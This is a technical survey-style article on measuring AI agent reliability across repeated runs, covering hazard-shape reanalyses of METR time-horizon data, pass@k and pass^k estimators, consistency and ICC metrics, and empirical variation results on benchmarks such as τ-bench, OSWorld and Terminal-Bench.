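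Zhao proves more generally that if a logistic curve based on the logarithm of human time has slope β, some mix of tasks could have produced it with any within-task shape k of at least β. The shape k works like κ, but it describes the hazard within each task rather than the average over tasks. A curve with a slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a slightly falling, constant or steeply rising hazard. Adding more tasks with one run each would not narrow the range of possible k.

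In a simulation with a constant hazard on every task, a Weibull curve fitted to single runs had a κ of 0.53. This is lower than any of Hamilton's figures for the best models, so those figures don't show that the hazard falls. Ord had noted in a 2025 footnote that averaging over different tasks can make the hazard appear to fall.

### How a second run restores the missing information

In the table, the agent passes both of two runs on 62.5% of ten-minute tasks, the same as its pass rate for one run on twenty-minute tasks. If the hazard is constant, these rates should match, because two ten-minute runs expose the agent to the same total risk as one twenty-minute run.

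If the hazard rose during a task, the second half of a twenty-minute run would be riskier than a fresh ten-minute run, so two ten-minute runs together would be as risky as one run on a task shorter than twenty minutes. If the hazard fell, they would be as risky as one run on a task longer than twenty minutes.

In Zhao's model, the agent's success probability on a task is

p = exp(-Z × (t/s)^k)

Z is a difficulty factor that differs from task to task. Two independent runs both pass with probability p², which doubles the quantity inside the exponential, just as multiplying the task length by 2^(1/k) would. The curve for two successes out of two is therefore the single-run curve shifted toward shorter tasks by a factor of 2^(1/k), whatever the mix of difficulties. Researchers can estimate k from the distance between the two curves.

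The table shows three values of k that could all produce the same single-run curve, with a slope of 0.8.

| k | Hazard during a task | Two runs are as risky as one run on a task this much longer | Both of two runs pass at the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Falls | 2.38 times | 33% |
| 1 | Constant | 2 times | 36% |
| 2 | Rises | 1.41 times | 43% |

In the GPT-5 pattern, both of two runs pass on about 42% of tasks near the horizon, close to the value in the row for a rising hazard. This is only a rough indication because it comes from rounded shares for one agent.

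The direction of the hazard doesn't depend on the Weibull formula. Zhao shows that if the average hazard up to each point never increases as the task gets longer, the factor is at least 2 at every length.

### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's data

METR's first release has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and its second has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second isn't an independent replication. For each model with enough repeated runs, Zhao estimated 1/k, which is 1 if the hazard is constant, above 1 if it falls and below 1 if it rises. Zhao resampled task families to get a 95% interval for each estimate.

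None of the more than 600 combinations of model and analysis that Zhao counts as evidence produced an interval entirely above 1, so the data provide no evidence that hazards fall. Zhao stresses that this isn't evidence against falling hazards either, since many intervals include values on both sides of 1.

The results are more informative for the strongest models, the five in the first release with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes: o4-mini, o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. All five had intervals for 1/k entirely below 1, even when Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, which gave estimates from 0.24 to 0.43. At these values, two runs of a one-hour task are as risky as a single run of a task lasting 71 to 81 minutes. With a constant hazard, they would be as risky as a single run of a two-hour task.

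In the second release, the result depends on which runs and tasks the analysis includes. The table shows how many of the strongest models had intervals entirely below 1.

| Runs and tasks included | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Pairs from different batches only | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tasks of up to 4 hours only | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Tasks with measured human times only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
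| Tasks with estimated human times only | Not available | 0 of 6 |

Smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, which could account for some of the zeros. But the estimates also moved toward 1. Across all the models Zhao could analyze in the second release, the median 1/k was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for tasks with measured human times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated human times. Zhao suggests errors in human times or a different mix of tasks may be responsible, but could not identify the cause.

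Merlet Echavarría's result also suggests a rising hazard. In Zhao's model, the horizon for four successes in four is the ordinary horizon divided by 4^(1/k), or a quarter of it if the hazard is constant. Ratios of 2.33 and 2.39 correspond to 1/k of about 0.61 and 0.63. But they come from the same METR data, so they are not independent support.

### What the hazard result depends on

If runs of a task share more than the task itself, they agree too often, which looks like a rising hazard under Zhao's method. For the strongest models, raising the estimates of 1/k to 1 would require an extra correlation of 0.57 to 0.77 in the first release, or 0.26 to 0.65 in the second. The batch test makes correlations that large unlikely in the second release. For the five models in the first release, the test's interval of -0.43 to 0.82 was too wide to exclude them, so Zhao relied there on pairs from different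 batches.

The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. METR's shortest tasks come from a different collection than its longest ones, so this assumption may be false. Zhao calculated that a mix of tasks that changes with length could move the estimate in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian's model allows the spread to vary with length, but they did not use it to study hazards.

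Zhao could use only tasks with at least two runs, and had to assume that any link between a task's difficulty and an evaluator's decision to repeat it did not change with task length. In two artificial examples with a constant hazard, breaking this assumption raised 1/k from 1 to 1.14 in one and 1.73 in the other. Most of the analyses left out runs that crashed, and the method requires a similar assumption about them.

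Another assumption is that the single-run curve is logistic. When Zhao allowed any curve that falls with task length, every interval included 1 and was too wide to be useful.

Random errors in the recorded human times would make 1/k too high, so correcting for them should strengthen the case for a rising hazard. A rough correction lowered the median 1/k for the strongest models from 0.39 to 0.34 in the first release and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the second. But if the true times vary at random around the recorded ones, 1/k needs no correction, and these corrected values are too low.

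Even if all these assumptions hold, k describes what happens inside a task only if a two-hour task is like a one-hour task followed by another hour of the same process. Testing this would require the same task at two lengths, which METR's data never include. Longer tasks may instead contain harder problems, with difficulty growing faster than the time humans need. An agent could then have a k above 1 without becoming more likely to fail as it works.

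Zhao also did not correct for the large number of intervals, some of which would fall below 1 by chance. AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, and Zhao reports having checked the proofs and results.

Under Zhao's argument, Ord's and Hamilton's curves can still describe how success varies across tasks. In METR's tests on held-out task families, a Weibull curve predicted results about as well as a logistic one. But the argument does undermine using such a curve to infer what happens during a single run. Pranay Mahendrakar (2026), whom Zhao cites, similarly argues that the competing accounts describe different levels of the same data, and recommends attempting each task repeatedly and publishing how success rates are distributed across tasks.

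Experiments that follow an agent step by step provide more direct evidence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes tests in which researchers gave models the knowledge and plans they needed, so the models only had to carry them out. In models without extended reasoning, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps. Qwen3 in its reasoning mode stayed fairly stable, even at turn 100. The direction of the hazard may therefore differ between agents.

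*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an accelerating hazard, but its projections also show how an average can hide what happens within a task. It projects a success rate of 42% over 8 steps and 24% over 100, alongside a mean reliability of 0.61 per step. An agent with a reliability of 0.61 on every step would complete 8 steps only 2% of the time. The projections therefore probably average over cases with very different reliability, with the most reliable accounting for nearly all the success at 100 steps.

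Zhao proposes settling the question by running agents repeatedly on several lengths of the same task, such as its first hour and its first two hours. Researchers could also insert errors and see whether the agent recovers or makes further mistakes.

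## How is consistency across runs measured?

Evaluators measure an agent's consistency in several ways. Two hypothetical agents with the same average score help compare these measures. Agent A solves the same 60% of tasks on every run. Agent B has a 60% chance of solving any task on any run.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on single runs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
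| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Share of unanimous pairs, five runs each | 1 | 0.09 |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Princeton outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

These values are calculated from the agents' true success probabilities. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate them from a few runs, and some common shortcuts give wrong results.

### At least one success, or all successes

If an agent's success probability on a task is p and its runs are independent, then

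pass@k = average over tasks of 1 - (1 - p)^k

pass^k = average over tasks of p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all of them do. When k is 1, both equal the average score. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as measuring whether the agent can complete a task if it is allowed to retry, and pass^k as measuring whether it can reproduce its success.

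Pass@k suits tasks whose results are easy to check. A programmer with good automated tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes. If nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one, a pass@5 of 0.99 is of little use. Pass@k alone also can't show consistency, because as k grows, a task the agent solves occasionally scores almost as high as one it always solves.

Pass^k suits work in which every failure matters, but it depends on both ability and consistency. Agent A has a pass^5 of 0.60, and an agent with a 90% chance of passing each task would have almost the same, 0.59. Their average scores differ much more, at 0.60 and 0.90, so evaluators should report the average beside pass^k.

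As k grows, pass^k falls toward the share of tasks the agent never fails, and pass@k rises toward the share it can solve at all. A pass^3 score from one benchmark is therefore not comparable to a pass^8 score from another.

### τ-bench and the origin of pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to measure how reliably a customer service agent succeeds across repeated attempts at a task. Code generation researchers already used pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, but a customer service agent usually gets only one chance with each customer.

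The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, the agent looks up or changes records in a database to help a simulated customer. The team wrote the customer's instructions so that only one final state of the database is correct. The instructions and the database's behavior are the same in every run, so runs differ only in what the agent and the simulated customer write.

A program checks the final database and whether the agent gave the customer the required facts. An agent can pass these checks even if it breaks the rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, so a high pass^k doesn't prove that the agent follows the company's policy every time.

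The best model the team tested, GPT-4o, averaged 61% on retail tasks and 35% on airline tasks. Its pass^8 on retail was below 25%. That figure would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had the same chance of success on every task, like agent B, and 61% if it had been like agent A. GPT-4o was between the two, since it solved some tasks reliably but had varying results on many others.

Yao and colleagues also used repeats to find faulty tasks. They ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent at least 40 times on each retail task, then checked the instructions for every task it rarely or never solved.

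A later version, *τ²-Bench*, added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, as a caller does when a technician asks them to change a setting on their phone. *MUA-RL* (2025) reports that this domain has 114 tasks. The simulated customer's tools and what it can observe limit its behavior, so it has less room to stray from the task. A program builds the tasks from small parts, which lets the designers control how complex each task is.

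Another extension of τ-bench, τ-trait, gives the customers different personas and adds telecom and telehealth tasks. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, reports pass^k on both τ-bench and τ-trait. An agent's pass^k may be lower on τ-trait because the customers are more difficult or the subjects are unfamiliar, even if the agent is no less consistent on any given task.

### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

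Suppose an agent has passed c of its n runs on a task. Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k for that task as

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only passes. If an agent passed three runs out of five, three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.30. The estimate of pass@k is 1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k). Only one of the ten pairs contains two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.90. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

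Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) warn in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that raising the observed success rate to the power k gives estimates of pass^k that are too high on average. For three passes out of five, this method gives a pass^2 of 0.36 instead of 0.30. The table shows the size of the error for pass^3 when an agent with a success probability of 0.5 makes three runs.

| Passes in three runs | How often this happens | Observed rate cubed | C(c, 3) / C(3, 3) |
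|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.125 |

Cubing an agent's observed pass rate on a task overestimates its chance of passing three independent runs. If the agent passes half the time, the true chance is 0.5 cubed, or 0.125, but the cubed rate from three runs averages 0.25. A task with two passes out of three scores about 0.30, even though one run failed. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove the error, because the estimate is too high on average for every task the agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. With five runs per task, the estimate still averages 0.20.

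The formula p^k works only within a single task, so raising the whole benchmark's average score to the power k underestimates pass^k. For agent A, it gives 0.6^5, or 0.08, when the true pass^5 is 0.60.

An unbiased estimate of pass^k needs at least k runs per task. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this limit for pass@k, and it must also hold for pass^k because swapping passes and failures turns one problem into the other. Five runs per task can therefore give an unbiased estimate of pass^5 but not of pass^8.

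To go further, an evaluator has to assume something about how success probabilities vary from task to task. Tironi and colleagues assume these probabilities follow a beta distribution or a mixture of several, fit that distribution to the observed passes, and use it to calculate pass^k for any k. They tested this on mathematics and science questions that models had answered 80 times each. Using ten answers per question, they estimated pass^60 with an average error of 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. When there were at least k answers per question, the direct estimate was more accurate than the fitted one.

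The questions needed only written answers, so the method may work better or worse on agents. Long extrapolations depend heavily on the assumed distribution. For example, an agent that passes five runs out of five could have a success probability of 0.95 or 1. Its pass^60 would be about 0.05 in the first case and 1 in the second.

### Whether the runs agree

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of agent-task pairs whose runs all passed or all failed. With n runs per pair, this share equals 1 minus the difference between pass@n and pass^n, because only pairs with mixed results count toward pass@n but not pass^n.

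The share of tasks on which all runs agree shrinks as the number of runs grows. Agent B's runs would all agree on 52% of tasks with two runs per task, 28% with three and 9% with five, even though its behavior stays the same. The measure also treats four passes out of five the same as three out of five.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton, use a smoother scale for what they call outcome consistency:

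outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ - 1)²

Here p̂ is the share of a task's runs that the agent passed. In the Princeton tests, which use five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs end the same way, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The formula equals 1 - p̂(1 - p̂)/0.25, where 0.25 is the largest variance a pass/fail result can have.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains a mistake in how an early version of the paper calculated this measure. The old formula divided an estimate of each task's variance by p̂(1 - p̂), the variance that goes with the observed success rate. The estimate included the usual correction for small samples, which made it larger than p̂(1 - p̂) whenever results were mixed. The consistency score then came out negative, and the formula replaced it with 0, so the old score was in effect the share of unanimous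 pairs. Removing the small-sample correction alone would have left every mixed task at exactly 0, so the new formula also needed the fixed 0.25. Outcome scores from different versions of the paper are comparable only if they use the same formula.

Even the new score is too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance on every task should score 0, but with five runs it averages 0.20 because some tasks get lopsided results by chance. Agent B should score 0.04 but averages 0.23. The Princeton team deliberately left out the correction for this because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed. That is reasonable if every agent has five runs, but without the correction, the same agent scores higher on average with three runs than with ten.

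To estimate an agent's underlying consistency, an evaluator can take the share of pairs of runs that have the same outcome, double it and subtract 1. On average, this gives the right value with two or more runs.

The unanimous share and outcome consistency depend only on whether the agent passed each run, not on what it did. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to the same question therefore gets a perfect score on both.

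### The intraclass correlation

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes the intraclass correlation (ICC) as a measure of reliability for agents. In terms of the between-task variance B and the within-task variance W,

ICC = B / (B + W)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 when all the variance in an agent's results lies between tasks, and 0 when all of it lies between runs of the same task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) describes the ICC as depending on both how much the tasks vary in difficulty and how consistent the agent is.

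To estimate W for pass/fail tasks with n runs each, an evaluator can calculate p̂(1 - p̂) × n/(n - 1) for each task and average the results. B is the variance of the task averages minus W/n, the amount luck adds to that variance. With five runs per task, agent B's ICC would be about 0.17 instead of 0 without this subtraction.

### The path and the cost

Two runs can both pass a task in different ways. This may matter to a company that has to audit an agent's work or budget for it, so Rabanser and colleagues also measure the consistency of the agent's actions and resource use.

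Two scores measure how consistent an agent's actions are by comparing every pair of runs of the same task. The distributional score compares how often each type of action occurs. The difference between two runs is their Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The sequence score compares the order of the actions. Here the difference is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Each score is 1 minus the average difference over all pairs of runs and all tasks.

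Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and searches, reads, tests and edits in another. The distributional score is 1, because both runs contain the same four types of action. Changing one sequence into the other requires substituting two of the four actions, so the sequence score is 0.5.

An agent that repeats the same wrong steps also scores 1, so a high score doesn't mean the path was good. Low scores aren't always bad either. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with several ways to solve a problem may cope better with obstacles, and they suggest leaving these scores out where variety is welcome.

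For resources such as cost, time and the number of calls to outside services, they use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

resource consistency = exp(-average coefficient of variation)

For example, an agent might use 1,000 tokens and 3 tool calls on one run, then 50,000 tokens and 47 tool calls on an identical request. The coefficients of variation for tokens and tool calls are about 0.96 and 0.88, which give a consistency score of 0.40. As described, the calculation includes only successful runs, so that an agent doesn't appear erratic just because it gives up early on some runs. A task therefore needs at least two successful runs to count toward the score. The score measures how steady an agent's resource use is, not how high it is.

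The overall Princeton consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. An agent that scores 0.1 on outcomes and 0.9 on the other two would get 0.63 overall, so a buyer who mainly cares about getting the same result each time should look at the outcome score separately.

### Three traps

An agent that fails every task on every run counts as perfectly consistent, with all of its pairs unanimous and an outcome consistency of 1. Faulty tasks can have the same effect, because an agent that does the job properly may fail every run if the answer key is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and others found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser's team kept only the other 26, accuracy rose clearly but consistency didn't reliably improve. One possible reason is that the faulty tasks had been adding perfectly consistent failures. Pass^k avoids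 this problem because failures don't raise the score.

Consistency also rises automatically as accuracy approaches 0 or 1. An agent that passes 95% of its runs has few failures to spread across its tasks. An agent with an average score of m has an outcome consistency of at least (2m - 1)², with equality when its chance of passing is the same on every task.

| Average score | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
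|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 |

Outcome consistency depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. If a new model raises an agent's chance of success on every task from 80% to 95%, the agent's outcome consistency rises from 0.36 to 0.81, even though its failures are still spread randomly across tasks. When two agents differ in accuracy, that difference may explain part of any gap in their outcome consistency.

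The ICC removes this effect. It equals the amount by which outcome consistency exceeds the minimum in the table, divided by 1 minus that minimum. Agent B's outcome consistency is at the minimum for its accuracy, so its ICC is 0.

The ICC depends on how varied the tasks are. If an evaluator adds one trivially easy task and one impossible task for every task that agent B has already attempted, the agent's ICC rises from 0 to 0.68, although it is as unpredictable as ever on the original tasks. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each run of every task has an ICC of 0, even though it would pass all five runs on 77% of tasks. For an agent that passes everything, the ICC is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. ICCs from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared, and a low ICC doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is undependable.

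### Identical repeats, reworded requests and injected faults

Evaluators can measure consistency by repeating a task under identical conditions or by deliberately changing the conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) has separate settings for the number of identical repeats, how heavily the evaluator rewords the request, and how often tools fail.

Rabanser and colleagues also separate consistency from what they call robustness. To measure robustness to wording, they had GPT-4o write five new versions of each request that kept its meaning but added the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of a real user. The score is the accuracy on the new versions divided by the accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. It compares only averages, so an agent would get a perfect score if the new wording made it fail ten tasks it had passed before and pass ten it had failed.

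The evaluation uses the same kind of ratio for faults. Each tool call has a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. In the published pseudocode, the software retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls fail permanently. The faults are random, so they may differ between two runs of the same task. To measure consistency under faults, an evaluator would have to make the same calls fail on every run.

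Running an agent once on each of five rewordings of a task cannot separate the effect of wording from the variation between identical runs. If the agent passes three of the five, it may always pass with those three wordings and never with the other two, or it may have a 60% chance of passing with any wording. The evaluator has to repeat each wording to find out which is true.

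## How consistent have agents been when tested?

In recent tests with five runs per task, individual agents passed some runs and failed others on 4% to 50% of tasks. The tests used different tasks, scaffolds and scoring rules, so only part of this range reflects differences between the agents.

### How often five runs disagree

*CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found the lowest share of tasks with mixed results across runs. It tests agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, using 50 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark chosen so that agents' scores would match those on a larger set of 295. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, attempted each task five times. It earned full credit in all five runs on 42 tasks, in four runs on 2 tasks, and in none on the other 6.

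Both lapses happened in the same run. Four of the five runs scored 91.62% and the other scored 87.62%, a difference of two tasks out of 50. Two unrelated lapses would fall in the same run one time in five, so this may be a coincidence, but something may also have gone wrong in that run.

The agent's methods varied more than its results. In one task, it had to clean up a column of movie titles in a spreadsheet. It succeeded every time, but sent between two and seven batches of actions. The seven-batch run took 97 seconds because the agent entered separate formulas row by row, while the two-batch run took 40 seconds because it filled the whole column at once.

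*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest share of mixed results. It tests coding assistants on 16 programming jobs, with a second model playing either a neutral or an irritable user, which makes 32 combinations of job and user. The team ran GLM-5.1 five times on each combination, choosing a mid-range model because it was likely to show variation. It passed the automated checks in all five runs on 15 combinations, failed in all five on 1, and had mixed results on 16.

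Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, compared more models on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks in fields such as health and finance. They ran every agent five times per task in the same scaffold. A script grades each result as a pass, a partial success or a failure, and a task counts as varied if its five grades aren't all the same. The team also analyzed five public leaderboard runs per task for agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 command-line tasks and gives no partial credit.

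| Model | Varied on Agents' Last Exam | Varied on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | Not tested |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not tested | 30% |
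| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 42% |

The grading scripts didn't cause this variation. When Sediqin's team ran them five times on the same saved work from Agents' Last Exam, every task got the same grade each time. The team also left out runs that failed for technical reasons, such as a crashed environment. But 50 tasks give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for Opus 5's 22%, for example, runs from 13% to 35%.

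Most of these shares are close to those from SWE-bench Verified, where the two agents described earlier would have mixed results on 27% and 37% of tasks over five runs.

### Steady totals, unsteady tasks

GLM-5.1 had mixed results on half of the AgentLens combinations, but its overall score hardly changed from run to run. Its score on the benchmark's quality index, which ranges from 0 to 100, averaged 67.28 over the five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94.

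The way the benchmark calculates the index explains most of this. GLM-5.1's pass rate should vary by about 6 percentage points between runs, given how often it passed each combination. The index averages the pass rate with five scores from a model judge, so a 6-point change in the pass rate moves the index by 1 point. Podivilov and colleagues attribute 60.5% of the variance in the index to the pass/fail checks.

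They take the steady index as a sign that their compact test is stable, and the index does seem steady enough to separate agents several points apart. They also describe the variation as confined to a small set of cases, but it affected 16 of 32. A programmer who wants to know whether the assistant will finish a particular job can't tell from the index.

An agent that passes a task once may fail it on another run. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them all five times.

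Sonnet passed 19.3% of all runs, or about 17 tasks in a typical round. Twelve of those were tasks it always passed and about five were tasks it passed only sometimes, so inconsistent tasks accounted for about 30% of its passes in a typical round, not half. The share was higher on Terminal-Bench, where 68 of the 180 passes in the agents' first runs were on tasks that the same agent failed at least once in its five runs.

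Repeats of a recorded pass tend to score lower than the original, and repeats of a recorded failure tend to score higher. This is a selection effect, since repeats of a run with full marks can only match it or score lower. In one extreme case, Gemini 3.6 Flash got full marks on the recorded run, then zero on all five repeats. Sediqin's team counted the task as stable because the five repeats agreed with one another.

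### Do mixed results gather near the agent's limit?

Most of the variation comes from a minority of tasks. In Sonnet 4.6's 87-task test, with scores from 0 to 1, the median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 across its repeats, while the varied tasks had a standard deviation of 0.350. GPT-6 Astra got the same score in every run on 48 of its 50 OSWorld tasks.

It is harder to show that the tasks an agent passes on some runs and fails on others lie near the limit of its ability. This requires a separate measure of difficulty, because calling a task "near the limit" when the agent sometimes passes it only restates the result.

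METR's data include a measure of task difficulty, the time a human needs. GPT-5 both succeeded and failed across repeated runs on about a third of the tasks near its 50% time horizon, compared with 17% of all agent-task pairs in METR's data. These figures cover different agents, but they are consistent with the idea that runs disagree more often on tasks of borderline difficulty.

Agents' Last Exam gives little support to the idea that results vary mainly on tasks near the limit of an agent's ability. If they did, tasks that earned partial credit in the original run should vary much more than tasks the agent passed or failed. The table shows the percentage of tasks whose results varied, grouped by the grade of the original run. Each percentage for a single model is based on 11 to 22 tasks.

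| Model | Originally a pass | Originally partial | Originally a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 47% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 23% | 47% | 18% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 17% | 29% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 15% | 17% |
| All five | 24% | 30% | 28% |

Partial results were the most likely to vary for only two of the five models, and with all models combined, the shares that varied were similar across grades. A partial score can change to either of the other grades, so it should vary more even if difficulty has no effect. But partial credit is a poor measure of how close a task is to the limit of an agent's ability, because an agent may reliably complete half of a task and never complete the rest.

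Mixed results also vary in how often the agent passed. GPT-6 Astra passed each of its two mixed tasks four times out of five. GLM-5.1 passed 3 of its 16 mixed combinations once, 5 twice, 4 three times and 4 four times. On the 9 it passed two or three times, a single run is about as likely to fail as to pass.

### Does consistency depend on the agent or the task?

The original comparison ran five models on the same 50 tasks in the same scaffold. Depending on the model, results varied between runs on 18% to 46% of the tasks. Sediqin's team concludes that instability depends on the agent as well as the task. A repeated test of one of those agents weakens this conclusion.

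Sonnet 4.6 was tested in two separate rounds with the same settings. Its results varied between runs of the same task on 25% of tasks in the 87-task round and 46% in the 50-task round, although the 50 tasks were chosen at random from the 87, balanced by difficulty and original grade. At the 87-task round's rate, results would have varied on about 13 of the 50 tasks, but they varied on 23. If the true rate were the same in both rounds, a gap this wide would appear by chance only about 1% of the time. Something outside the settings, such as the provider's service, may have changed between rounds.

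Whatever the cause, two tests of the Sonnet agent differed by 21 percentage points, while results across all five models spanned 28 points. If Sonnet's lower result were used instead of its higher one, the five models would range from 18% to 28%, a spread that chance alone could produce.

The models' ranking by consistency also changes between benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol varied least on the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam but tied for most variable on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench. Opus 5 varied less than Opus 5.5 on Agents' Last Exam but more on Terminal-Bench. The differences on Terminal-Bench may not come only from the models, because each leaderboard entry used its own scaffold and settings.

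GPT-6 Astra's consistency also depends on the test, so its consistency on one kind of work is a poor guide to its consistency on another. It had mixed results on 4% of the OSWorld tasks over five runs, but on 18% of the CWE-bench security tasks over only four.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, provide the clearest evidence that the task matters, because they ran the same set of agents on every task. They built four scientific tasks in which the agent has access to specialist models and must work out which one to use, if any, and how to run it. They varied five settings:

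- how much the agent knows about the specialist model
- whether it writes out its reasoning and keeps it
- how firmly the prompt asks it to check its work
- whether it has 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- which of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model it uses

This gives 432 configurations. The team ran each one five times on every task, for a total of 8,640 runs.

They then applied Princeton's outcome consistency formula to whether each completed run clearly beat a trivial answer.

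| Task | Outcome consistency | Average run time |
|---|---|---|
| Find promoters, which are control regions, in human DNA | 0.99 | 278 seconds |
| Answer astronomy questions | 0.91 | 188 seconds |
| Predict how RNA molecules fold | 0.83 | 476 seconds |
| Estimate the redshift of galaxies from images | 0.73 | 344 seconds |

Results on the redshift task also depended heavily on the instructions. With no information beyond the task itself, about 90% of completed runs failed to beat the trivial answer. When the agent knew how to load and call the right model, 66% to 76% failed, depending on the time limit. With a full recipe, none failed, and all completed runs matched the specialist model's score. The agents were the same in each case, so the difficulty was in working out the method.

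*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), which studies agents that work through a graphical interface, separates three possible causes of inconsistency: chance in the model and environment, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the agent's plan from run to run. It treats changes of plan as a separate cause even when the instructions are clear. The recipe in the redshift task removes ambiguity and leaves the agent little to plan, so that experiment can't separate the effects of ambiguity and planning.

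### Why 54% and 22% are not comparable

Wiedmann and colleagues report that about 54% of the variance in scientific agents' scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. Sediqin's team found that differences between runs of the same task accounted for only about 22% of the variance for Sonnet 4.6 on 87 tasks. The two percentages are shares of different totals, so they don't show that the scientific agents were more than twice as erratic.

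Sediqin's team followed one agent across many tasks, so the other 78% reflects differences in task difficulty. Wiedmann's team subtracted each task's average score before comparing configurations within tasks. This removes differences in task difficulty from their total, so repeats account for a larger share of it.

The share of variance that comes from repeated runs also depends on how much the configurations differ. In the astronomy task, repeats accounted for 93% of the variance among runs that beat the trivial answer. Nearly every run, whatever its configuration, used the same weak specialist model and got a similar score, so there was little variance between configurations.

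The 54% covers three of the four tasks and includes only runs that beat the trivial answer. Over all completed runs on those three tasks, the share rises to about 61%, because a few very bad scores add a lot of variance. Excluding runs based on their results can bias the estimate, so Wiedmann's team gives both figures.

AgentLens and OSWorld are easier to compare with each other, since both record a pass or a failure for one agent over five runs. Their published counts give an intraclass correlation of about 0.36 for GLM-5.1 on AgentLens and 0.93 for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld. Astra earned full credit on 87% of runs, but this high average doesn't explain its consistency. If it had the same chance of success on every OSWorld task, it would have had mixed results on about half of them instead of 4%. The comparison can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tasks, and AgentLens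 has a simulated user whose replies add variation.

### Do newer models vary less?

Princeton's AI Agent Reliability Tracker covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. GAIA's questions often require web browsing or reading files. The team reports that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

The latest version adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

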